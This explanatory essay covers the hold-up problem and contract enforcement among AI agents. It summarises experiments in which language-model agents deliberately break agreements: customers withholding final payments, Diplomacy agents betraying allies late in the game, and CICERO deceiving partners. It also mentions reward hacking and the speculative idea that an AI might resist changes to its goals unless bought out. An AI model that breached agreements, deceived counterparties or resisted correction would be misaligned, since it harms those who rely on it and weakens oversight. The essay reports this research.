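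Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian described the problem in 1978. Their best-known example was Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors with specialised dies. Coase later disputed that any hold-up happened there. Williamson used the same problem to explain why firms merge with their suppliers. In 1986, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart added that the owner of a machine or factory decides whatever a contract leaves open, so ownership affects who is willing to invest. In 1988, Hart and John Moore modelled contracts that the parties can renegotiate, and showed that both sides may still invest too little.

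The threat of hold-up also wastes effort before anyone invests. Each side bargains for terms that protect it and for terms that would help it hold up the other (Klein 2009, *Asset Specificity and Holdups*).

### Adapting a unit for one buyer

Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) tested hold-up on 960 people in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* A recent experiment with AI agents uses the same cost and values. A seller can adapt a unit for one buyer at a cost of 8. The unit is worth 10 to the buyer without the adaptation and 22 with it, and is worth nothing to anyone else. Adapting therefore raises welfare by 22 − 10 − 8 = 4. The buyer can see whether the seller has adapted the unit, but no court can verify it, so a contract can't make the price depend on it.

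Suppose there is no contract, and the buyer makes a single offer after the seller has decided whether to adapt. Backward induction, which starts from the last move, gives the subgame-perfect equilibrium:

1. The seller accepts any positive price, because it has no other customer. If it has adapted the unit, the 8 is gone either way.
2. The buyer therefore offers next to nothing, say 1, whether or not the seller has adapted.
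3. The seller foresees this. Adapting would cost it 8 and bring in nothing extra, so it doesn't adapt.

Welfare is 10 instead of 14. Even an equal split of the unit's value wouldn't fix this, because adapting would raise the price from 5 to 11, and the extra 6 doesn't cover the cost of 8. The seller adapts only if it expects to get at least two-thirds of the added value.

An option can solve the problem. Suppose the buyer has the right, but not the obligation, to buy the unit for 15 after seeing whether the seller adapted it, and the two can't trade at any other price. The buyer will pay 15 for a unit worth 22 but not for one worth 10, so the seller has to adapt the unit to make the sale, and each ends up with 7.

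The buyer would refuse to sign a contract to buy at 15 whether or not the seller adapts, because the seller would not adapt and the buyer would pay 15 for a unit worth 10.

The option also fails if the buyer can let it lapse and make a new offer. The buyer then offers 1 for the adapted unit, and the seller accepts because losing 7 is better than losing 8.

| Terms | Seller's payoff if it adapts | Seller's payoff if it doesn't | Result |
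|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | −7 | 1 | Doesn't adapt |
| Fixed price of 15 | 7 | 15 | Buyer won't sign |
| Firm option at 15 | 7 | 0 | Adapts |
| Renegotiable option at 15 | −7 | 1 | Doesn't adapt |

The firm option works only if the parties can commit to a ban on new offers, which both may later want to lift. If the seller doesn't adapt under the option, a unit worth 10 to the buyer goes unsold, and both would gain from a sale at any price between 0 and 10. If the seller does adapt and the buyer lets the option lapse, both would again gain from a new deal.

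### When a contract survives renegotiation

Whether a renegotiable contract helps depends largely on whose payoff the investment improves. Suppose the unit is worth 22 to the buyer whether or not the seller invests, and the seller can spend 8 to cut its own production cost from 12 to 0. The net gain is again 4. Without a contract, the buyer offers just enough to cover the production cost, and the seller gains nothing by lowering it. So the seller doesn't invest and ends with 0, and the buyer ends with 10.

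Now suppose a contract gives the seller the right to deliver the unit for 10. If the seller invests, it delivers and ends with 2, while the buyer gets 12. The buyer can ask for a lower price, but the seller can refuse and deliver anyway. If the seller doesn't invest, it would lose money by delivering at 10, so the buyer has to offer 12 and the seller ends with 0. The seller therefore invests. Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995) proved that option contracts in which the seller decides whether to deliver can achieve efficient investment and trade if courts can verify delivery.

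Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) showed in *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment* that an ordinary fixed-price contract can also work, even if nobody knows how much the buyer will need. Suppose an investment saves the seller 1 on each unit it makes, and the buyer will need either 3 or 7 units with equal probability, so the saving averages 5. If there is no contract and the two split the gains from trade equally, the seller keeps only 2.5 on average. The table shows what the seller keeps if they have an enforceable contract for 5 units and split the gains from changing the quantity.

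| Units the buyer needs | Total saving | Seller keeps without a contract | Seller keeps with a contract for 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |

When the buyer needs only 3 units, the seller keeps more than the whole saving, because it could insist on making all 5 and the buyer has to pay it to make fewer. Edlin and Reichelstein call this excess a "breach subsidy" and the shortfall when the buyer needs 7 units a "holdup tax". If the contract sets the right quantity, the two cancel out on average.

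Neither contract helps the seller in the original example, because adapting the unit raises the buyer's payoff, not the seller's. A right to deliver at a fixed price would pay the seller just as much for an unadapted unit. *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting* (Hausch and Che, 1999) proves that, for investments of this kind, if the parties can't commit not to renegotiate, no contract does better than signing nothing and bargaining after the investment is made.

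Later economists found exceptions by changing how the parties bargain. In *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments* (Evans, 2002), one party sets the terms after both have invested, and the other has an option to trade on those terms. Because the option never expires, the bargaining has several equilibria. In one, the parties trade on the stated terms, and in another they hold out for a new contract. If they choose between these according to whether each of them invested, both have a reason to invest. This works only if the parties treat each other differently depending on who invested, even though the investment is already sunk. Evans cites evidence that people do this.

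Repeated dealings can help because a buyer that underpays now may find no adapted unit later. According to *Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Holdup Problem*, a fixed-price contract that is worthless in a single deal can support higher investment when the parties keep trading, though in some cases they do better with no written contract. In the model in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup* (Che and Sákovics, 2004), the parties can keep investing until they agree on terms, and patient parties need not underinvest.

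### What language-model agents did

*Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) compares these contracts between AI agents. The researchers told Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to maximise their owners' profit in 96 business scenarios, such as the sale of a water-treatment unit to an aquarium. Each model played both seller and buyer against the other, and Sol also played itself. The researchers added a version with no contract, in which the rules mention 15 as a common, non-binding price.

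| Terms | Human pairs in which the seller invested | AI pairs in which the seller invested |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 41.5% | 0% |
| Non-binding price of 15 | not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price of 15 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Firm option at 15 | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option at 15 | 67.2% | 0% |

The agents followed the theory exactly. All 288 sellers with a firm option adapted the unit, and none of the 864 sellers who had no contract, a non-binding price or a renegotiable option did so. Every buyer refused to sign the fixed-price contract, which 46 of 64 human pairs had signed.

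In an experiment with human participants, Hoppe and Schmitz found that a renegotiable option raised investment from 41.5% to 67.2%. They argue that ordinary concern for the other person can't explain the increase, because the buyer is just as free to be generous without a contract. They suggest instead that the price named in the contract becomes a reference point. The seller feels entitled to 15 and may reject an insulting offer, so a buyer who expects this offers more.

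Yao and colleagues looked for the same effect in their agents. No seller in the main games adapted without a firm option, so the researchers asked new buyer agents directly what they would pay for an adapted unit. None offered more than 1 for a unit worth 22, and none used the renegotiable option. In another test, buyers that had already agreed to trade with a seller continued their own conversations. Some Opus buyers were more generous in this test, offering at least 8 for an adapted unit in 11 of 64 cases without a contract and in 3 of 64 with the renegotiable option. But on average no group of buyers offered more than 1.43 extra for adaptation, so a seller that relied on their generosity would have lost money.

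The researchers also told 768 seller agents that they had already adapted the unit, then offered them either 1 or half the cost of adapting. All of them accepted, whether or not a contract named a price. One Opus seller, facing a loss of 23 or 24 in a version with tripled amounts, explained that the cost was "already spent" and that rejecting the offer "buys no future leverage".

The result didn't depend on the instruction to maximise profit. It also held when the rules described the deal in plain business language without payoff formulas, when they no longer stated the deal was a one-off, and when the researchers paired DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Sol. Across all these variants, 5,194 sellers reached the decision without a firm option. Two adapted, and both lost money.

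### Changed prices and a seller that sets the price

Yao and colleagues tested whether the models had simply learned that options protect investments. They changed the price of the firm option so that adapting would lower the seller's profit. In one case, adapting cost 9 and raised the unit's value from 24 to 58, but the option price was 17, so the buyer would have bought the unit without the adaptation. In another, the seller had to adapt to make a sale at 21, but adapting cost 30. In a third group of cases, the price was higher than the value of even the adapted unit, so the buyer would never buy. Of the 185 sellers that reached such a decision, 184 didn't adapt. They seem to have worked out the payoffs instead of following a simple rule.

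In another test, the seller, not the buyer, named the final price. Without a contract, all 192 sellers now adapted. They asked for 21 or 22, and every buyer accepted. With the renegotiable option, none of the 192 adapted. If a seller adapts, the buyer uses its option to get the unit for 15, and the seller earns 7. If the seller doesn't adapt, the buyer lets the option lapse and the seller can charge about 10. The option therefore protects the buyer from a high price but removes the seller's reason to invest. Owners who add an option as a precaution could make matters worse if the seller has more bargaining power.

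This is strong evidence about one kind of deal, in which the agents meet once, know the rules and end with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The agents couldn't exchange messages freely, make counteroffers or build a reputation. A renegotiable contract might regain some value if they could. Language models were accommodating in the earlier haggling experiments, and they might be again in a longer conversation. The comparison with people is looser, since Hoppe and Schmitz's subjects played in a laboratory, with a different interface and for real money. Yao and colleagues also imposed the ban on new offers through the rules of the game, so they didn't test whether owners could enforce one.

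### Gaps in contracts and in reward functions

A contract that paid the seller for adapting would solve the problem if a court could verify the adaptation. Contracts leave out many other useful terms, for reasons listed in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018). Besides the limited foresight that Williamson stressed, the parties may find some terms too expensive to write or enforce, or plan to renegotiate once they know more. A party may also keep quiet about a gap because raising it would reveal private information.

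Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions, which tell an AI system how much each outcome is worth, have gaps for similar reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should expect such gaps rather than treat them as accidents. A planner that taxes or rewards other people's agents should expect gaps too, because it is writing part of those agents' reward functions.

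One response is to choose carefully who decides what the contract leaves open. Grossman and Hart's theory gives ownership to the party whose decisions outside the contract affect joint profit most. If the buyer in the original example owned the seller's business, it would pay 8 to gain 12. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, the equivalent for an AI agent is to reward it for the wider results of its work. For example, a system that tags photos for a social network could also earn rewards for keeping users and avoiding bad publicity.

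Another response is to weaken the rewards for what is easy to measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for a measurable task can draw effort away from an unmeasurable one, as when teachers paid for test scores neglect creative problem-solving. Adaptation can be unmeasurable too, so if a planner rewards a supplier's agent for each unit it delivers, the agent has even less reason to spend time adapting the units.

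Renegotiation can also become a problem between a designer and its own agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a powerful AI system that can resist changes to its goals might need "buying out" before it accepts a new reward function. Its original reward function would then affect the terms of the buyout, much as an old contract affects the terms of a new one. They describe this as speculative, but it gives designers a reason to plan for later changes when they choose the first reward function.

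Human contracts rely on more than their written terms. A worker whose contract pays only for moving boxes will still walk around a vase, because a court, an employer or the worker's own conscience would penalise breaking it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to learn to predict such penalties and weigh them when deciding how to act. This would help with gaps in a contract that an outsider can judge afterwards. But no court can tell whether the seller adapted the unit, so the seller would have to rely on the buyer's conscience or on a shared sense of what is fair. The contract may have created something like that shared sense among Hoppe and Schmitz's subjects, but it hardly did among the agents, even when their instructions didn't mention profit.

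### Planners can hold agents up too

Hold-up can still occur when a planner announces its charges before anyone invests, because the planner can change them afterwards.

Suppose A can spend 6 on a tool that halves the harm its jobs do to B, from 4 per job to 2. The correct tax then falls from 4 to 2, and A runs five jobs. A ends with 25 before paying for the tool and 19 after, compared with 16 without it. Welfare also rises from 16 to 19, so a planner that always sets the tax equal to the harm gives A the right incentive.

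But once A has bought the tool, the planner can leave the tax at 4. A then runs four jobs, and the planner collects 16 instead of 10. Welfare is only 1 lower than with the correct tax.

| What happens | Jobs | A ends with | Planner collects | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doesn't buy the tool, tax of 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| A buys the tool, tax falls to 2 | 5 | 19 | 10 | 19 |
| A buys the tool, tax stays at 4 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 18 |

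A planner that needs revenue may prefer the last row to the second. If A expects this, it doesn't buy the tool, and welfare stays at 16. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the general point in 1977 that the best policy to announce may no longer be the best to carry out after people have acted on it, so even a well-meaning government may be tempted to break its word. Economists call this time inconsistency.

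Even without greed, a planner that values equality may be tempted to share out A's gains once A has made them. A planner that learns also can't easily promise fixed rates, because it is useful for its ability to change them. The planner experiments described earlier are little help here, because their agents could mostly change course without losing an investment.

A planner can reduce the fear by committing to a formula instead of a rate. Promising to charge the measured harm per job would give A a reason to buy the tool, which a promise to keep the tax at 4 would not. But the planner then has to measure the harm honestly, even though overstating the harm would bring in more revenue.

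### A tax that cures hold-up

A planner that can commit to a policy may be able to solve hold-up where no renegotiable contract can. Rosenkranz and Schmitz (2006), in *Can Coasean bargaining justify Pigouvian taxation?*, propose a tax that doesn't require the planner to know whether the seller has invested. The buyer owes a percentage of the difference between a fixed sum and what it pays the seller, so each extra dollar it pays the seller lowers its tax bill.

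Suppose the buyer and seller in the original example bargain as equals and the rate is 50%. The buyer now spends only 0.5 for each 1 the seller receives, so the agreed price doubles, from 5 to 10 for an unadapted unit and from 11 to 22 for an adapted one. Adapting earns the seller an extra 12 and costs it 8, so the seller adapts.

The planner can choose the fixed sum so that both sides gain. If the sum is 10, the buyer deducts more than it owes, so the planner pays it 6. The planner can recover this by charging the seller a flat 6. The seller then ends with 22 − 8 − 6 = 8 and the buyer with 6, whereas each would have had 5 without the scheme.

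The correct tax rate equals the buyer's share of the bargaining power. In the main games of Yao and colleagues, the buyer had all of it, so the rate would have to be 100%. At any lower rate, the buyer would still offer next to nothing. A planner that doesn't know who has the stronger position can only set a rough average rate. In one of Rosenkranz and Schmitz's examples, where every division of bargaining power is equally likely, a single rate of one-third achieves 75% of the best possible surplus, compared with 67% without the tax.

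The two parties could cheat by reporting a high price and secretly returning part of it. Rosenkranz and Schmitz assume that audits and penalties prevent this.

For the tax to work, the seller must also trust the planner to keep the deduction. If the planner abolished it after the seller had adapted, the price would fall to 11 and the seller would end with 3, which is less than the 5 it would get without adapting. A seller that expects this won't adapt.

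### Whose promise is easier to keep

All these remedies protect an investment by limiting what someone can do later.

| Remedy | Why the investor invests | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm option | The buyer has to pay the agreed price or go without | Both parties agree on a new price |
| Investor names the price | It collects most of the value it adds | An option or price cap for the other side |
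| Common ownership | One owner pays the cost and gets the gain | Weaker incentives within the firm |
| Repeated deals | A buyer that underpays loses future trade | Deals that are rare or about to end |
| Tax with deductible payments | The buyer agrees to a higher price | A wrong rate, secret refunds or repeal |
| Tax equal to measured harm | The agent pays less when it does less harm | The planner changes the formula |

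A private contract has one clear advantage, which is that neither side can change it alone except by breach, whereas a planner can raise a tax without asking anyone. A new government or a platform that needs money may raise the tax even if the original planner meant to keep its promise not to.

But a firm option is vulnerable to renegotiation. When the seller accepts 1 for the adapted unit, both parties want the new deal, so neither has a reason to enforce the old one. By contrast, when a planner breaks its promise, the agents that invested lose money and have reason to complain. If they can appeal to a court that the planner doesn't control, the planner's promise may be easier to enforce than the option. If the planner also judges disputes, as on many private platforms, agents have more reason to trust a contract.

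Planner-set incentives and contracts can also make each other more credible. A platform could sign a contract with A that fixes the tax formula and compensates A if the formula changes. It could also protect a firm option between two agents by refusing to process a sale at any price other than the one agreed in the option. A platform funded by commission would be a poor choice to enforce the option, because it earns more from a low-priced sale than from no sale.

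## Enforcement: what makes an agreement between agents binding

In the reinforcement-learning experiments, signing a contract changed the agents' rewards inside the game, so no agent could sign and then refuse to pay. The theorem that bargaining maximises welfare relies on this enforcement. Agents that work for real owners, however, can sign an agreement and then ignore it.

Suppose A may run as many jobs as it likes on the shared server, and B agrees to pay A 6 to run no more than four. One of them has to act first, either B by paying or A by limiting its jobs.

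| What happens | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 36 | −24 |
| Both keep the deal | 38 | −22 |
| B pays first, then A runs six jobs anyway | 42 | −30 |
| A stops at four jobs first, then B doesn't pay | 32 | −16 |

The agent that acts first can end up worse off than with no deal, because the other agent does best by cheating. Both agents can foresee this, so they make no deal, A runs six jobs, and the gain of 4 is lost.

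The deal can hold only if an agent expects to lose more than it gains from a breach, which means failing to do what the contract requires. If B pays first, A gains 4 by breaching. A penalty just above 4 is enough to deter A if it follows every breach, but if it follows only one breach in four, it must exceed 16. Enforcement therefore depends on whether someone can observe a breach and how much they can take away from the agent that commits it.

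### Broken deals in Diplomacy

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied broken agreements among agents playing Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over territory on a map of Europe. Players negotiate before each round of moves, but the rules don't require them to keep their agreements.

The agents negotiated in a simple formal language. In one version, two agents could agree not to attack each other for a turn. In another, they could agree on the exact moves both would make. When the program forced agents to keep these agreements, those that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as those that couldn't.

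The researchers then added agents that could break agreements. The more sophisticated kind signed a deal, then looked for its best move on the assumption that its partner would keep the deal. Agents of this kind won two to three times as often as the honest negotiators.

Refusing to negotiate further with agents that had broken a deal (deviators) reduced their advantage, but retaliating against them worked better. A retaliating agent chose moves that maximised its own chance of winning minus the deviator's. When most of the players retaliated, deviators won less often than the retaliators.

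Finally, the researchers tuned a deviator to choose the best moment for its first breach against six retaliators. It did best by waiting until it had a lot to gain and its opponents were too weak to retaliate. In the games where it broke a deal, it did so on average at turn 82 of 101 in one version and turn 93 of 110 in the other. It kept at least 99.7% of its contracts and won only 1.0–1.7% more often than the retaliators.

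The threat of retaliation protected nearly all the deals, but it weakened towards the end of the game. An agent that attacks a deviator also gives up moves that would have helped it win. Kramár and colleagues found that their population of retaliators was only close to an equilibrium, so learning agents might gradually stop punishing.

Meta's CICERO, an agent that played Diplomacy with people in ordinary English, had the same incentive to break agreements. Its developers had tried to make it honest, but according to *AI Deception* (2023), it betrayed its allies once they no longer helped it win.

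### Language models that sign and then breach

The most detailed evidence on current models comes from *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026). In its test, ContractSim, models acting as a customer and a caterer negotiate a supply contract in plain English and then carry it out. The models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, each told to maximise its own payoff.

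In the negotiation stage, the two agents exchange proposals for up to 50 rounds. A contract sets prices and schedules for payments and for deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup. The agents can add clauses for things that might go wrong. Only the caterer knows how much ingredient prices vary and how often ingredients spoil or fail to arrive.

The agents reached a deal in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of contracts across all environments left at least one side worse off than no deal. The contracts were fairly efficient when prices and supplies were predictable. In one of the two most uncertain environments, only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average, and in the other, seven did.

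A simple program that started with high demands and gradually lowered them did better than the models, although it also didn't reveal its private information. The models added clauses for shortfalls, such as a lower payment after a missed delivery, only when prompted, and the resulting contracts were hardly any easier to fulfil.

The performance stage lasts 11 weeks, with payments in odd weeks and deliveries in even ones. The researchers gave the models 180 ready-made contracts to separate breach from bad negotiation. In the main comparison, each model's partner was a program that kept the contract until the model broke it, then stopped cooperating.

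The models broke the contract in 16–90% of these games, depending on the model and its role. The table lists all three suppliers and the customer that breached most often.

| Model and role | Games with a breach | Average payoff | Payoff of a program that keeps its word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, customer | 90% | 366 | 344 |
| Claude Opus 5, supplier | 42% | 54 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, supplier | 29% | 55 | 49 |
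| Gemini 3.6 Flash, supplier | 16% | 41 | 49 |

As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol usually withheld the final payment after receiving all the goods. The last delivery is due in week 10 and the last payment in week 11, so by then the supplier has nothing left to withhold. This is much like the late betrayals in Diplomacy.

A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classified about 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56% of the suppliers'. In one case, a Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs, then decided that giving up those payments was cheaper than continuing. The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches.

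Sajja and Zimmermann then added instructions not to breach first, or told the models that they would deal with the same partner again. Breach fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games, but profit also fell. With both additions, the customers' payoffs dropped to roughly those of the program that keeps its agreements, and the suppliers' payoffs dropped well below those of the program.

The researchers had told the models to maximise their payoff in a game with no fines, courts or renegotiation, so breach was often the best way to follow instructions. The results therefore don't show that the models are unusually dishonest. But a real owner might give an agent the same instruction, and the other side couldn't see it. Asking for honesty also lowered profit, so an owner has a reason not to ask for it unless something outside the agent punishes breach.

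### Contracts that compile to code

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents' own agreements are enforceable in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. In their game, CT-Bench, two players cross a small board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so a player often needs the other's help. Reaching the goal is worth 20 points and each unused chip 5, which gives players a reason to keep their chips.

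Without a contract, the players could promise to pay for each other's later steps. On average they failed to honour 32% of these promises, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smallest Qwen model.

The researchers compared this with two kinds of contract about who pays for which squares. For a coded contract, another model turned the negotiated terms into a short structured file that both players had to approve. The game then transferred the chips automatically, and a player that couldn't pay scored zero. For a natural-language contract, a judge model reread the whole negotiation at each turn and decided whether the deal covered the move.

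Coded contracts raised the players' joint reward from 77% to 89% of the maximum. The difference was larger on boards where each player needed chips from the other.

| Terms | Games in which both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| No contract | 61% |
| Natural-language contract | 46% |
| Coded contract | 79% |

Natural-language contracts did worse than no contract, though weak enforcement doesn't seem to be the reason. Natural-language and coded contracts both covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed four chips from each other in total, so they still had to trade. With a natural-language contract, they proposed less than half as many further trades as with a coded one. When they refused a trade, they usually said the contract already covered what they needed. The coded contract's precise list of squares may have made it easier to see what was missing.

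On boards where one player could reach the goal alone, coded contracts raised the weaker player's reward by 68% and left the stronger player's about the same. This improves welfare, but the stronger agent's owner has little reason to sign. Wyse and colleagues also let players share the points for reaching the goal, which could compensate the stronger player. The resulting contracts were often very lopsided.

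The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama models and two Qwen models, all much less capable than today's best models. Each played only against a copy of itself, and most played each board only once under each kind of contract. Better models might write natural-language contracts with fewer gaps, but ContractSim suggests that they would also be good at recognizing when a breach would benefit them.

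### Escrow and self-executing code

CT-Bench could enforce coded contracts because the game controlled the chips. Escrow can make a real contract enforceable in a similar way. B deposits 6 with the server's operator, who pays A if the log shows four jobs and otherwise returns the money to B. A then gets 38 by keeping the deal and 36 by breaching it, so neither agent has to trust the other.

If two agents have no operator they both trust, a smart contract can hold the money. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that agents need such contracts because nobody can sue an agent, and describes the program as agreement, escrow and court in one. Agents can already write these programs. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes a project in which language-model agents negotiated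 agreements and then enforced them as smart contracts.

A smart contract can act only on data that reach it. If the data come from a sensor, somebody has to vouch for the sensor. If a court can't verify whether a seller adapted a unit for its buyer, code can't either.

Another limit is that the program can take only what the parties deposit. If A could cause damage worth 1,000, a deposit of 6 would hardly deter it. A larger deposit would deter A, but it ties up money that the owner could use elsewhere, and an agent with little money may be unable to make any deal.

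But self-executing code could help prevent renegotiation. A firm option protected the seller's investment only if the parties couldn't renegotiate the price. If the product is digital, only the program can release it, and the program can't change the price, then a buyer that lets the option lapse can't come back with a lower offer. With a physical product, the parties could trade outside the program.

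The same rigidity can also harm outsiders. A court can refuse to enforce an agreement between two sellers to fix prices, but a smart contract would still collect the agreed fine from a seller that undercut the other. A planner would have to find and punish the people behind the contract, since refusing to enforce it would no longer be enough.

### Checking each action before it happens

Escrow settles the payment after an agent has acted. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes blocking a breach before it happens. The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which is its only way to reach the outside world. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. A small program checks the proof, and the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

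In the main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and get a visa. The contract caps spending at €2,000 and lets the passport go only to the consulate. An AI model that both parties choose in advance must rate the hotels at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee.

1. The agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent can't prove that the booking is allowed, and the Airlock blocks it.
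2. The agent asks for a rating, and the hotel scores 5. The agent asks again, but the Airlock has recorded the first answer and returns it.
3. The agent receives a fraudulent email asking for the passport. It tries to send the passport, and the Airlock blocks this too.
4. The agent tries to collect the fee before the visa has arrived and fails. Once the hotels are booked and the consulate has granted the visa, it can prove this and gets the €300 without the family's approval.

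The Airlock doesn't need to infer the agent's motives. The agent has to find a proof, and the Airlock only has to check it, which is much easier. The paper proves that the contract's conditions hold whatever the agent does, provided that the Airlock's software works and the descriptions of the agent's tools are accurate.

Those assumptions matter because a false description of a booking tool could let a bad booking through. If the rating model scores a terrible hotel highly, that score still counts. Ciliberto and colleagues also acknowledge that enforcement can't fix a contract with the wrong terms.

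A's owner can also still act outside the Airlock. If B pays for a contract that limits A to four jobs, A's owner could start another agent to run two more. To prevent this, the server's operator would have to recognise that both agents belong to the same owner, or put every agent on the server in an Airlock.

Preventing breach is not always better than punishing it. Suppose A promises to stop at four jobs, but then an urgent order makes the fifth and sixth jobs together worth 20 to A instead of 4. They still harm B by 8. If A can breach and pay 8 in damages, A gains 12 and B is no worse off than if A had kept the deal. An Airlock would block the jobs until B agreed to change the contract, and B could ask for almost 20 in return.

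The British research agency ARIA is funding work on several of these tools through *Scaling Trust*, a programme worth nearly £50 million. The programme pays for open-source tools for negotiation and verification, basic research, and an "Arena" in which agents will try to outwit one another. Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design are building the Arena with ARIA. The agency first planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2026 and now expects to do so in early 2027.

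In the first version of the programme's thesis, ARIA compares two ways to make commitments credible. Secure hardware, which can prove what software it is running, is practical now but easier to compromise. Advanced cryptography gives stronger guarantees but is still too slow for many uses. One proposed challenge would have two agents share private data inside hardware that erases it if they don't reach a deal. This could help with concealed values, since an agent could reveal what it wants without weakening its position in later talks.

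### Reputation

An agent may keep a promise because it wants more deals later. On the server, A gains 4 by breaching after B has paid, but loses the 2 that each future deal would have brought. If the chance of another deal after each one is δ, the expected loss is 2δ/(1 − δ), so A keeps its promise only if δ is at least two-thirds. If all of B's acquaintances also stop dealing with A, a lower δ is enough.

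Reputation can punish breaches that no court could verify, because a disappointed customer can go elsewhere without proof. But it can't take back what an agent has already gained, and it does little to deter an agent that is about to leave the market or can start again under a new name.

A public test of such a system began in January 2026, when the ERC-8004 standard went live on the Ethereum blockchain. It provides open registries where anyone can list an agent and clients can rate it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every listing and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found more than 170,000 registered agents, most of them placeholders.

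| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid registration file and a working service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Reviewers that look like coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid ratings once the fakes are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The ratings registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do it from another account. Few ratings come with evidence that the reviewer ever dealt with the agent. The standard also provides for a second registry for independent checks of an agent's work, which would help, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version of it on these blockchains.

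*AgentValve* (2026) reports that a single top rating is enough to lift a typical agent above a trust threshold of 90, and that a score does not limit how much money a buyer risks. An agent could earn a good score on many small deals and then cheat on a large one. Buyers could guard against this by limiting the size of each deal, or by accepting ratings only from reviewers who can prove they paid.

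Reputation seems to work better when the parties know who they are dealing with. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), five language-model agents negotiated repeatedly, and a deal needed four votes. After each game they rated one another, and a simple statistical rule for combining the ratings reliably identified the adversary among them. As the title suggests, the agents still have to turn that knowledge into agreements.

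### Courts and the agents' owners

A court can't effectively fine software, but it can take money from the software's owner. The legal scholar Deborah DeMott describes agentic AI as an instrument of its user, not an agent in the legal sense. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, welcomes this view, which gives no legal weight to a system's ability to act independently. The owner would then be a party to the contract, and the software would be a means of signing it.

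Existing law mostly accepts contracts that software makes. Many US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. The version in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents can probably bind their users to such contracts.

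In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template that countries can enact. Its main rules bear directly on agents that bargain:

- A contract isn't invalid just because no person reviewed it, because its terms are written in code, or because it relies on data that keeps changing.
- Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose. This holds even if the outcome was unexpected.
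- A party can't escape the legal consequences of breaking a rule just by pointing out that it used an automated system.

An optional article in UNCITRAL's text protects owners from some of their agents' mistakes. For example, if an agent offers to pay 600 instead of 6, the other party can't hold the owner to the offer when the owner couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party should have realised this. US law has similar safeguards. The Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* lets courts grant relief when a deal results from fraud or an electronic mistake. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) notes that the uniform act lets users reverse some mistaken transactions.

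These exceptions are reasonable, but they make agreements less certain, because an owner who regrets a deal could argue that its agent misunderstood. *Agentic commerce*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, raises a deeper doubt about agents that set terms by their own judgement. If the owner's instructions were vague, the terms may not express anything the owner intended.

An owner's consent may also not be enough if a third party objects. Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* reports that a US federal court issued a preliminary injunction in March 2026 in Amazon's case against Perplexity over its shopping agent. The court held that a user's permission doesn't override a merchant's explicit ban on such agents. Platforms may therefore be able to decide which agents can bargain on them.

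Courts can take more than the parties deposited, which gives them a big advantage over escrow. If A takes B's 6 and runs six jobs anyway, B ends up 8 worse off than if A had kept the deal. Damages of 8 exceed A's gain of 4, so A keeps its promise if it thinks the chance of having to pay is above one half.

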